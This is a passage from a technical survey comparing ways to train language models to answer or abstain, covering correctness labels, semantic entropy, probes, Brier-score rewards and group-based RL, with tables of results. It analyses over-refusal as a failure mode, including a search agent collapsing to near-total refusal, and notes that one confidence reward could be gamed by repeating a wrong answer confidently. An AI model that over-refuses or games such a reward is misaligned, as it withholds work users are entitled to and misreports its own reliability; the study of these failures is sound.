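Relabelling each failure gave the best overall honesty score, 75.9, compared with 68.9 for the ten-failure rule. This score averages prudence with 100 minus over-conservativeness. But the two sets of targets imply very different thresholds. If p is 0.2, all ten attempts fail only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the ten-failure rule usually teaches the model to answer, while relabelling each failure makes 80% of the targets refusals. Yang, Chern and colleagues also found that a higher cut-off made the model both more prudent and more conservative, the same pattern as in the table. The experiment therefore can't show which labels are better at a given threshold.

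In the last row, the target is a correct answer preceded by a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that", which the researchers matched to the success rate. If all ten attempts fail, the target is still a refusal. Accuracy hardly fell with these targets, which preserve more of the estimate than a plain choice between answering and refusing. A cautious user can also ignore answers that express doubt.

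Cheng, Sun and colleagues, whose default rule required all ten answers to be right, also let users choose the cut-off. They built a training set for each cut-off, from one right answer in ten to all ten, and put a number before each question to show how strict its cut-off was. They then fine-tuned a single model on all the sets together. Users can make this model more or less cautious by changing the number in the prompt, without retraining it.

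A success rate applies to only one model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from its own attempts, and separately on labels made from other models' attempts. With its own labels, it answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and refused another 19.2% that it knew. With Mistral-7B's labels, it answered 18.4% correctly and refused 27.7% that it knew. With Baichuan2-7B's labels, those figures were 8.9% and 36.4%. The other models' label sets also contained more refusals, which probably explains part of the change.

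The main drawback is the amount of computation. Generating ten answers to every question in TriviaQA's training and development sets produces almost a million answers, and a program has to grade them all. A strict cut-off also magnifies grading errors. If the program rejects 2% of right answers at random, a question that the model always gets right will pass a ten-out-of-ten test only 82% of the time.

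### Agreement between sampled answers

A model that knows a fact tends to repeat it, while one that is guessing tends to vary its answers. Researchers can measure this variation without knowing the right answer. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, draw ten answers to each question at temperature 1. A language model then checks which answers imply each other, and those that do go into the same cluster. If cluster i contains nᵢ of the ten answers, the semantic entropy is

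SE = −Σ (nᵢ/10) ln(nᵢ/10).

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if they all differ. If it is above a chosen cut-off, the target is a refusal. Otherwise, the target is the answer the model gives at a low temperature, whether or not it is correct. An older method, R-Tuning-U, computes the entropy from the exact wording, so it counts "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different answers.

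The calculation ignores whether an answer is right, so luck in the grading can't affect the label. But entropy doesn't measure p. In the invented cases below, the entropy cut-off is 0.75 and the attempt threshold is 0.5.

| Ten answers about a birthplace | p | Entropy | Target by entropy | Target by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 3 different wrong towns | 0.7 | 0.94 | refuse | answer |
| 5 right, 5 naming one wrong town | 0.5 | 0.69 | answer | either |
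| 2 right, 8 naming one wrong town | 0.2 | 0.50 | answer | refuse |
| 10 different wrong towns | 0 | 2.30 | refuse | refuse |
| 10 naming one wrong town | 0 | 0 | answer | refuse |

Labelling by entropy assigns a refusal to the question with the highest success rate because its three errors are all different, and an answer to the question with p = 0.2 because most of its errors are the same. In the last row, the model has a false belief, and this method makes the wrong town a training target.

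Tjandra and colleagues report hallucination rates up to 30.1% lower than with R-Tuning or R-Tuning-U for sentence-length answers, and up to 8.7% lower for short ones. However, they trained models at nine cut-offs and, for each entropy-based method, kept the best model, while R-Tuning had no cut-off to adjust. They chose the cut-off on a validation set, which required an answer key for its questions, and reported some of their results on the same set.

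Their measure for choosing the cut-off favours answering. For a model that gets C of D questions right and I wrong, it is

√((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²),

where lower is better. Attempting one more question improves the expected result if p is above I/(I + D − C). A model that gets half the questions right and a tenth wrong should therefore attempt any other question with p above 0.1/0.6, or 17%. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, it should require 50%.

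A later comparison is less favourable to entropy. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, fine-tuned two models on ParaRel with each kind of label and tested them on four sets of questions. They scored each model out of 100, combining how well it answered questions it knew before training with how well it refused the others.

| Model | Test questions | Correctness labels | Entropy of wording | Semantic entropy |
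|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | ParaRel | 79.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions | 43.5 | 44.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama3-8B | SciQ | 39.5 | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ParaRel | 82.7 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 54.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 38.7 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ | 48.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 |

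Correctness labels did best on ParaRel and TriviaQA, and one of the entropy methods did best on the other two datasets. Outside ParaRel, the training method mattered more than the labels. When An and Xu used the semantic-entropy training data with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, TriviaQA scores rose from 47.7 to 65.0 for Llama and from 45.4 to 72.0 for Qwen.

An and Xu's own method rewards a model for saying "sure" when at least five of its ten answers agree and "unsure" when fewer do. A model could always earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer all ten times and saying "sure", so they also reward correct answers.

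### Confidence in a single answer

Sampling ten answers is unnecessary if the token probabilities of one answer are informative enough. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) made the closest direct comparison of labels based on results with labels based on predicted success in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They measure confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's greedy answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the average of their logarithms is −0.31, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.73.

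The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of six models, using the same recipe but different labels. With correctness labels, as in R-Tuning, the target is "I'm not sure" if the model's answer was wrong. With confidence labels, the target is "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest confidence and the model's own answer for the rest. The researchers adjusted the confidence cut-off so that both versions of each model would answer about the same share of questions, known as coverage. The error rates below are percentages of the questions answered.

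| Model | Errors before training | Errors, correctness labels | Errors, confidence labels | Coverage, confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19% |

The 95% confidence intervals of the two error rates overlap for every model, so Asaria and colleagues detected no difference. They note that this doesn't prove the methods equivalent. They trained each version once, on 700 questions, and tested it on 700 others. At 8% coverage, Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 test questions, so its error rate of 28.6% has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, and a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

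Coverage also differed, at roughly 15% to 50% with correctness labels and 8% to 38% with confidence labels. A model that answers fewer questions can usually keep its error rate lower, so this difference may explain why confidence labels did slightly better on five of the six models.

Training on either kind of label led to many refusals. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 55.5% of the questions right. After training on confidence labels, it answered 38% of the questions and got 83.6% of those right, so its share of correct answers across all questions fell to 32%. Its average score still rose from 0.11 to 0.26, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

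The confidence signal separated right from wrong answers reasonably well before training, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.86. Its main weakness is confident errors, because the model's own wrong answer then becomes the training target. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were answered wrongly with confidence too high for the signal to flag. This figure must come from a much looser cut-off than those in the table, where wrong answers amount to at most about 7% of all questions, but it shows how many errors such a signal can miss.

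Correctness labels turn these errors into refusals, so they should have an advantage. None appeared, possibly because refusals of confident errors transfer poorly to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found much the same when it trained on errors that drew on a model's knowledge. Alternatively, the luck in single results may average out over similar questions, which would leave little for less noisy labels to improve. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart or rule out that it was too small.

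### Probes that learn from other questions' results

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the tests. The probe reads the model's state at the end of the task prompt, before any code is written, and has an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied a probe 48 tokens into the reasoning, before an answer had appeared. This probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text, but a fine-tuned language model that read the same text predicted the result better.

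An and colleagues use such a probe to label training data, in a method they call GeoDe:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each, and a grader marks the answers.
2. The researchers train a probe to predict these results from the model's internal state, x, at the last token of each question. The probe's estimate of p is σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
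3. They apply the probe to the remaining training questions and keep the quarter that lie farthest from the boundary w·x + b = 0, where the estimate is exactly one half.
4. The target is the correct answer if the estimate is above one half, and "I don't know" if it is below.
5. They fine-tune the model on these targets.

The probe is trained on single results, which are affected by luck, but it pools them over thousands of questions. The label for a new question therefore depends on how the model did on similar questions and not on any attempt at the question itself, which is equivalent to shrinkage with all the weight on the group.

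Researchers could also adapt the labels to other payoffs by moving the boundary. For an attempt threshold t, the target should be an answer if w·x + b is above ln(t/(1 − t)), which is 0 when t is 0.5 and 1.10 when t is 0.75. GeoDe always uses a threshold of 0.5.

An and colleagues calculate their TriviaQA scores the same way An and Xu do, and these scores show how much the labels and the filter each contributed.

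| Labels | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| one result per question (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| probe's prediction, no filter | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| probe's prediction, farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| ten results per question, unanimous only | – | 76.2 |

GeoDe beat R-Tuning by 2.7 points on Llama and 2.6 on Qwen. Replacing results with the probe's predictions alone raised Llama's score by 1.3 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.7. Most of the gain came from discarding ambiguous questions. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times gave nearly half of Qwen's gain without a probe. That rule also beat the version of GeoDe that reads the model's state after the answer instead of after the question, which scored 75.6. But the rule requires ten answers per question, while GeoDe requires one graded answer for each of the 10,000 probe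 questions and one reading of the model's state for each remaining question.

They attribute this to noisy labels near the boundary, which train the model in contradictory ways. The probe does perform poorly there, with an AUROC below 0.6 in the nearest tenth of the data. However, its labels seldom contradict each other, because questions with similar internal states nearly always fall on the same side of the boundary. This may be why training on the nearest quarter still gave Qwen a score of 73.2. Although the labels there are unreliable, it matters little which label a question gets when its p is close to one half.

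GeoDe's gains on other question sets varied. On Natural Questions, Llama's score rose from 58.7 to 64.0 and Qwen's from 58.7 to 61.6, but Qwen gained less than a point on SciQ and SimpleQA. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, R-Tuning did slightly better than GeoDe on Natural Questions.

What the model reads can also mislead a probe. In one of An and colleagues' examples, the question is who Anakin Skywalker was, and the probe's estimate starts at 0.98. It falls to 0.95 after a passage that mentions Darth Vader, the correct answer, and to 0.59 after another about Jake Lloyd, who played the character. The model then answers "Jake Lloyd". An estimate of 0.59 favours answering if the threshold is 0.5, but refusing if it is 0.75.

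False beliefs cause a different problem here than with confidence labels. If the probe wrongly predicts success, GeoDe's target is the correct answer from the data set, which the model may not know. Yang, Chern and colleagues tested such targets by fine-tuning a model on the correct answers to all its training questions, including those it had got wrong. Its accuracy on 1,000 easy questions that it had previously answered correctly fell to 87.7%. When the targets for questions it always failed were refusals instead, accuracy was 95.9%.

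### Labelling part of a response

A long response can be mostly right, so refusing the whole question may discard correct content. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to leave out only the parts they would probably get wrong. According to the full text (2025), the pretrained model writes five responses to each prompt, and a program splits them into fragments, such as single claims in a biography or steps in a mathematical solution. A larger model, Llama3-405B, compares the fragments with a reference and marks the errors. The researchers delete the wrong claims from a biography. In a mathematical solution, they replace everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

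To adjust how cautious the trained model is, they rank the five responses by the share of correct fragments and choose which one to edit. According to the paper's description, they use the most, second most or third most accurate, although its formula would select one rank lower each time. The setting is therefore a rank rather than a threshold on p. If each response has only one fragment, the third most accurate is correct exactly when at least three of the five are, so the most cautious setting amounts to a majority vote, while the most permissive produces a refusal only if all five attempts fail.

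HALT still bases its labels on results, so where the marker goes depends partly on where the model happened to slip. Averaging over many solutions should reduce the effect of luck, but the model may still stop too rarely. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It reaches the right final answer only 60% of the time, so at a threshold of three quarters it should refuse. But the first error occurs at any given step at most 5% of the time, which is too rare for greedy decoding to produce the marker.

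Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for high accuracy in biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine. The share of correct fragments rose from 51% with standard fine-tuning to 87%. Completeness, the number of correct fragments as a share of the number needed for a full response, fell to 53% of its level with standard fine-tuning. The full text also gives completeness figures of 51% and 25%. The 25% is probably the share of all the fragments needed, while the 51% and 53% are probably relative to standard fine-tuning.

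Grading fragments takes a lot of computation. For biographies, the 405-billion-parameter model has to judge each claim separately against a whole Wikipedia article. In a check of 300 responses per subject, it misjudged an average of 0.27 of the 9.6 claims in a biography and 1.14 of the 7.9 lines in a program. Each level of caution also needs its own trained model.

### Setting doubtful results aside

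Researchers can have a reviewer look for results that the work doesn't explain, instead of estimating p. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program that judges code changes. The labels are also results, such as whether a change passed its tests or whether engineers adopted it. A language model reads each change with its result, keeps the label if it can explain the result from the change, and otherwise sets the example aside.

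The test of the reviewer used two sets of changes in which about a quarter of the labels had been deliberately reversed. In the set where defects were often visible in the code, the reviewer set aside 13 of the 24 good changes mislabelled as failures, but only 16 of the 73 genuine failures. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%.

In the other set, only hidden tests could reveal the failures. Wrong labels fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the reviewer set aside 20 of 27 genuine failures along with 19 of 21 false ones. Dropping every failure label would have done just as well, leaving 11 wrong labels among 79, or 13.9%. Human engineers also missed most of these failures. Two teams, who didn't know the results, each reviewed 25 failed changes that the reviewer had set aside and called only two or three incorrect.

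The reviewer also missed most errors in the other direction, keeping 29 of the 33 bad changes that had a success label across both sets. A similar reviewer for refusals would probably let most lucky successes through.

Shahidi and colleagues didn't apply the method to refusals, but the same distinction should matter there. When a model works through a problem in writing, a reviewer could keep the refusal label on failed attempts that contain a visible mistake and set the other failures aside. A short answer about a birthplace contains no working to inspect, so the reviewer might set aside nearly every failure, leaving the model with few examples of refusing.

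### Using the estimate after the model answers

A developer can use estimates of success without turning them into training labels. The model answers every question, and a separate program withholds the answers whose estimated chance of being right is below the threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error.

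They compared the methods at equal coverage across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions refused with TruthRL, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when they used semantic entropy to decide which of the original model's answers to withhold, and 59.5% when they used simple log-probability. This suggests that a model's confidence in its own words is a weaker signal than agreement between its answers.

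TruthRL still had a lower error rate because it had also learned to answer more questions correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. Training for accuracy accounts for part of the gap with R-Tuning, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of R-Tuning's labels alone.

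This approach also lets the developer change the attempt threshold without retraining the model, but it requires computing the estimate each time someone asks a question. Semantic entropy requires several answers per question, whereas a probe needs only the answer the model would give anyway.

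## Rewards that use outcomes but favour good forecasts

Labels based on predicted success prevent luck in an attempt from affecting its training target. A method can also use every result without outcome bias if it treats each result as a test of a forecast. The model answers a question and states a probability q that its answer is right, and a program scores q against the result.

### Scoring a forecast

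The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

B = (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

E[B] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is the same formula Yang, Wu and colleagues derived for estimates of p, and it is lowest when q = p. A score is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

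For the birthplace question, where p = 0.7, we can compare an honest forecast with an overconfident one.

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecast scores better when the answer is right, which happens 7 times in 10. But it gains only 0.08 each time and loses 0.32 when the answer is wrong, so it does worse on average. Stating 0.9 every time gives the better total about 15% of the time over ten such questions, and about 1% of the time over a hundred. A judge can avoid outcome bias by adding up the scores over many questions instead of declaring the overconfident forecaster better after one right answer.

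### Stating the threshold in the question

A model can also be tested on its judgement without giving a number. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t). The expected payoff of an attempt is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The attempt threshold is therefore t itself. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues note that once the instructions state the threshold, a single model could be the best at every threshold.

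Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew t at random for each mathematics problem, put it in the prompt and used the payoffs above as the reward. The model learned to refuse, but it refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0. Wu and colleagues concluded that training on so many thresholds at once made the signal too noisy.

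*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues showed that this division can hide the size of the penalty. It does so whenever a group contains only two different rewards, such as when six of eight responses are refusals and two are errors.

| t | Penalty for an error | Advantage of a refusal / an error, without division | With division |
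|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +2.25 / −6.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |

With the division, the training signal can differ between the two thresholds only in groups that include right answers, errors and refusals. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

Without the division, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few errors at high thresholds can outweigh all the other rewards. He and colleagues multiply all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)ᵇ. This makes the expected reward for an attempt (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹(p − t), which is still positive exactly when p is above t. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model gets a strong signal early and a stable one later.

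He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, refusals rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Wu and colleagues' method or a fixed penalty behaved almost the same at every threshold. When they put the division back into their own method, the model no longer responded to the threshold, which supports their explanation. But the model also failed to respond when they kept b at 1 throughout, so removing the division was not enough by itself.

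The model follows the threshold only approximately. If it answered only when p was above 0.9, it would be right more than 90% of the time, but it was right 81% of the time. It does worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, its accuracy when it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold.

### One forecast for every threshold

Wu and colleagues had more success when they asked the model for a probability. Their reward comes from averaging the payoffs over all thresholds. Suppose a separate program gives the model's answer to the user if q is at least t and refuses otherwise. After rescaling, a right answer earns 1, an error −1 and a refusal 2t − 1, which leaves the attempt threshold at t. If all thresholds are equally likely, the refusals contribute

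∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = q − q².

The thresholds below q contribute +q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. The total is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which we can write as

reward = y − (q − y)².

This reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. Training on it prepares the model for every threshold, so a developer can choose one later.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the same reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and then states its confidence. They also trained models on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA and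 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

The last column below gives the Brier score a model would get by always stating its own average accuracy. A model has to beat this score to show that its forecasts distinguish between questions well enough to be useful.

| Source and test | Reward | Right | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
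| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | right answers only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | with Brier score | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | right answers only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | with Brier score | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
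| Wu and colleagues, SimpleQA | none (untrained model) | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Wu and colleagues, SimpleQA | with Brier score | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

On the kinds of question used in training, the Brier term greatly improved the forecasts and had little effect on accuracy. The forecasts were slightly better than a constant forecast on HotpotQA and mathematics, and better by a larger margin on BeyondAIME.

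Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. Their model ranked its SimpleQA answers better after training but was still far too confident. Always forecasting 6% would have scored much better than the model's own forecasts.

A separate classifier can forecast as well as the model itself on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right, and this classifier had a Brier score of 0.22 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on mathematics. But on six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model's own forecasts were better, averaging 0.21 against the classifier's 0.27.

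Stating a probability and following a stated threshold performed about equally well overall. He and colleagues scored both methods at a threshold t, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for an error and 0 for a refusal, then averaged the scores over ten thresholds and eight test sets. With the 4-billion-parameter model, stating a probability scored 0.173 and following a threshold scored 0.153. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.146 and 0.188. The model that stated probabilities used only multiples of 0.1, so a developer couldn't adjust its caution as finely.

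Such rewards are often criticised for varying too much from one attempt to the next. At p = 0.7, stating 0.7 instead of 0.9 raises the expected reward by only 0.04, but the reward for stating 0.7 is 0.91 after a right answer and −0.49 after a wrong one. Reliably detecting the difference between the two forecasts from separate samples would take roughly 2,700 responses with each. Damani and colleagues trained on 640,000 responses, 32 to each of 20,000 questions, so the luck could average out. A developer with a few hundred questions would probably get only coarse forecasts.

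### Paying more for refusing hard questions

Some researchers keep the plain choice between answering and refusing but let the reward for a refusal depend on the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Before training it to refuse, they estimate its success rate on each question with an earlier version of the model. A right answer then earns 1, an error 0 and a refusal

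1 − p₀^γ,

where p₀ is the estimated success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. At γ = 1, refusing a question with p₀ = 0.2 earns 0.8, and refusing one with p₀ = 0.9 earns 0.1.

If the estimate is accurate, this amounts to a fixed attempt threshold. An attempt earns p on average, so it beats a refusal when p + p^γ is above 1. The threshold is 0.50 for γ = 1, 0.38 for γ = 0.5 and 0.25 for γ = 0.2. A fixed refusal reward of 0.5 would give the same threshold as γ = 1, but would halve the difference in average reward between the better and worse choices.

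The estimate goes out of date if the model improves. Suppose p₀ was 0.2 and the model now succeeds 70% of the time. At γ = 1 a refusal still earns 0.8, so the reward favours refusing a question that the model has learned to answer. A lower γ reduces this problem, since the refusal earns only 0.28 at γ = 0.2.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also adjust the refusal reward when the model refuses more or less often than they expect across a batch of questions. They average the difference over several steps and round it, so that an unlucky batch doesn't change the reward. But the refusal rate they expect is the average of 1 − p₀^γ, which at γ = 1 is the rate for probability matching. If γ = 1 and every question had p = 0.7, a model that rightly attempted them all would refuse less often than the expected 30%, and the adjustment would raise the reward for refusing.

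The table gives averages over three sets of questions. Some models started reinforcement learning directly, and others were first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model.

| Start | Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| direct | fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| direct | by success rate, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
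| fine-tuned | fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| fine-tuned | fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| fine-tuned | by success rate, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 26.6% |
| fine-tuned | by success rate, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

The collapse at a refusal reward of 0.05 is surprising because attempting a question earns more on average than refusing whenever the chance of success is above 5%. An untrained search agent probably succeeds so rarely at first that refusing earns more, so it loses the race that Bottman and Oblomkov described. After fine-tuning, even a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 caused no collapse.

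Rewards based on success rates helped the fine-tuned models only a little, giving about two percentage points more right answers at similar refusal rates. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the best model with success-based rewards scored 0.299 and the best with a fixed reward scored 0.297. The clearer benefit was in preventing collapse, but the experiments don't show whether that came from the success rates or the batch adjustment.

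### Estimating success from the current group

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids outdated estimates by using the responses the model is producing anyway. The model gives eight responses to each question. If at least one is right, the question counts as solvable, so a right answer earns 1 and both refusals and errors earn −1. If none is right, a refusal earns 1 and an error earns −1.

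This makes the reward depend on luck again, because one lucky success changes the reward for every refusal in the group. If p is 0.1 and the model attempts the question eight times, it gets at least one right answer 57% of the time, and any refusal in that group would earn no more than an error. If p is 0.3, all the attempts fail 6% of the time in groups of eight and 24% of the time in groups of four.

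The luck is different each time the model sees a question, so it can average out, but the average depends on the size of the group. Suppose refusals are rare and one appears beside G − 1 attempts. It earns 1 only if all of those attempts fail. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, training favours refusing when

(1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ > p,

which means p below 0.32 for groups of four, 0.20 for groups of eight and 0.13 for groups of sixteen. In Guan and colleagues' procedure the payoffs set the attempt threshold, whereas here the researchers change it whenever they change the group size.

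Refusals also hide evidence that a question is solvable. If p is 0.3 and the model refuses half the time, a group of eight contains no right answer 27% of the time, compared with 6% if it never refuses. The break-even point for groups of eight rises as the model refuses more, to about 0.28 when it refuses half the time and towards 0.50 when it nearly always does. For questions with p between 0.20 and 0.50, refusals can therefore lead to more refusals.

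Gao and colleagues guard against this by training in two stages. In the first stage, on half the questions, the model gets a reward only for a right answer, which keeps it attempting them. The second stage uses the group-based reward for all the questions. When they used the group-based reward from the start, Llama-3.1-8B got 36.0% of the test questions right and refused 50.0%. With two-stage training, it got 42.7% right and refused 40.6%.

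The test questions below come from Natural Questions, the set used for training. The last column uses payoffs of 1, 0 and −1.

| Model | Method | Right | Refused | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed reward of 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
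| Qwen2.5-7B | prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed reward of 1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Both models gave more correct answers with KARL than with the fixed reward, but also made more errors. At a threshold of one half, KARL was slightly better for Llama and worse for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which neither method used in training, KARL was better for both models by about four points.

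Smaller groups caused more refusals, as the calculation predicts. With groups of four, Llama refused 56.8% of the questions and got only 32.2% right. Gao and colleagues attribute this to solvable questions that the model happened to miss. The calculation also predicts fewer refusals with groups of sixteen than with groups of eight, but the rate was about the same, at 42.2%.

### Deciding whether to ask for help

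Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same labels. Before attempting a question, the model decides whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers label each question by having the original model attempt it five times. A mathematics question is labelled "solve" if any attempt is right. Multiple-choice science questions are easier to guess, so they need at least three right answers.

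In the simplest supervised version, the model learns to output only the label. In two others, it learns to give an explanation first, written either by the model itself or by a stronger model that had been given the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, and the reward is 1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

They then test each trained model again, because training may have changed what it can solve. The first number in each cell below is the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to the model's performance on questions it should solve and questions it should hand over. The second is the share of the model's original problem-solving accuracy that it kept.

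| Questions | Model | Label only | Own explanation | Stronger model's explanation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40, 10.5% | 0.68, 91.9% | 0.69, 73.1% | 0.80, 98.8% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 0.73, 84.3% | 0.67, 98.2% | 0.60, 106.2% | 0.75, 100.9% |
| Mathematics | OLMo2-7B | 0.30, 2.1% | 0.84, 96.6% | 0.83, 92.8% | 0.89, 101.9% |
| Science | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.49, 37.3% | 0.61, 89.5% | 0.55, 81.1% | 0.67, 102.1% |
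| Science | Qwen3-14B | 0.20, 6.7% | 0.61, 92.5% | 0.60, 95.1% | 0.57, 100.3% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best decisions for all six models on mathematics. On science it was less consistent, matching the best supervised version on two models and doing worse on the largest. It preserved the models' ability to solve problems, whereas training on bare labels often destroyed it. When that ability is lost, labels made before training are badly out of date, because the model can no longer solve questions marked "solve".

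This damage could explain part of the gap, so Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues also tried supervised methods designed to limit it. On mathematics with two small Qwen3 models, the best of these scored 0.73 and 0.75 and kept about all of the models' ability, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. Both approaches used the same labels, which were partly determined by luck, so cleaner labels can't explain the difference.

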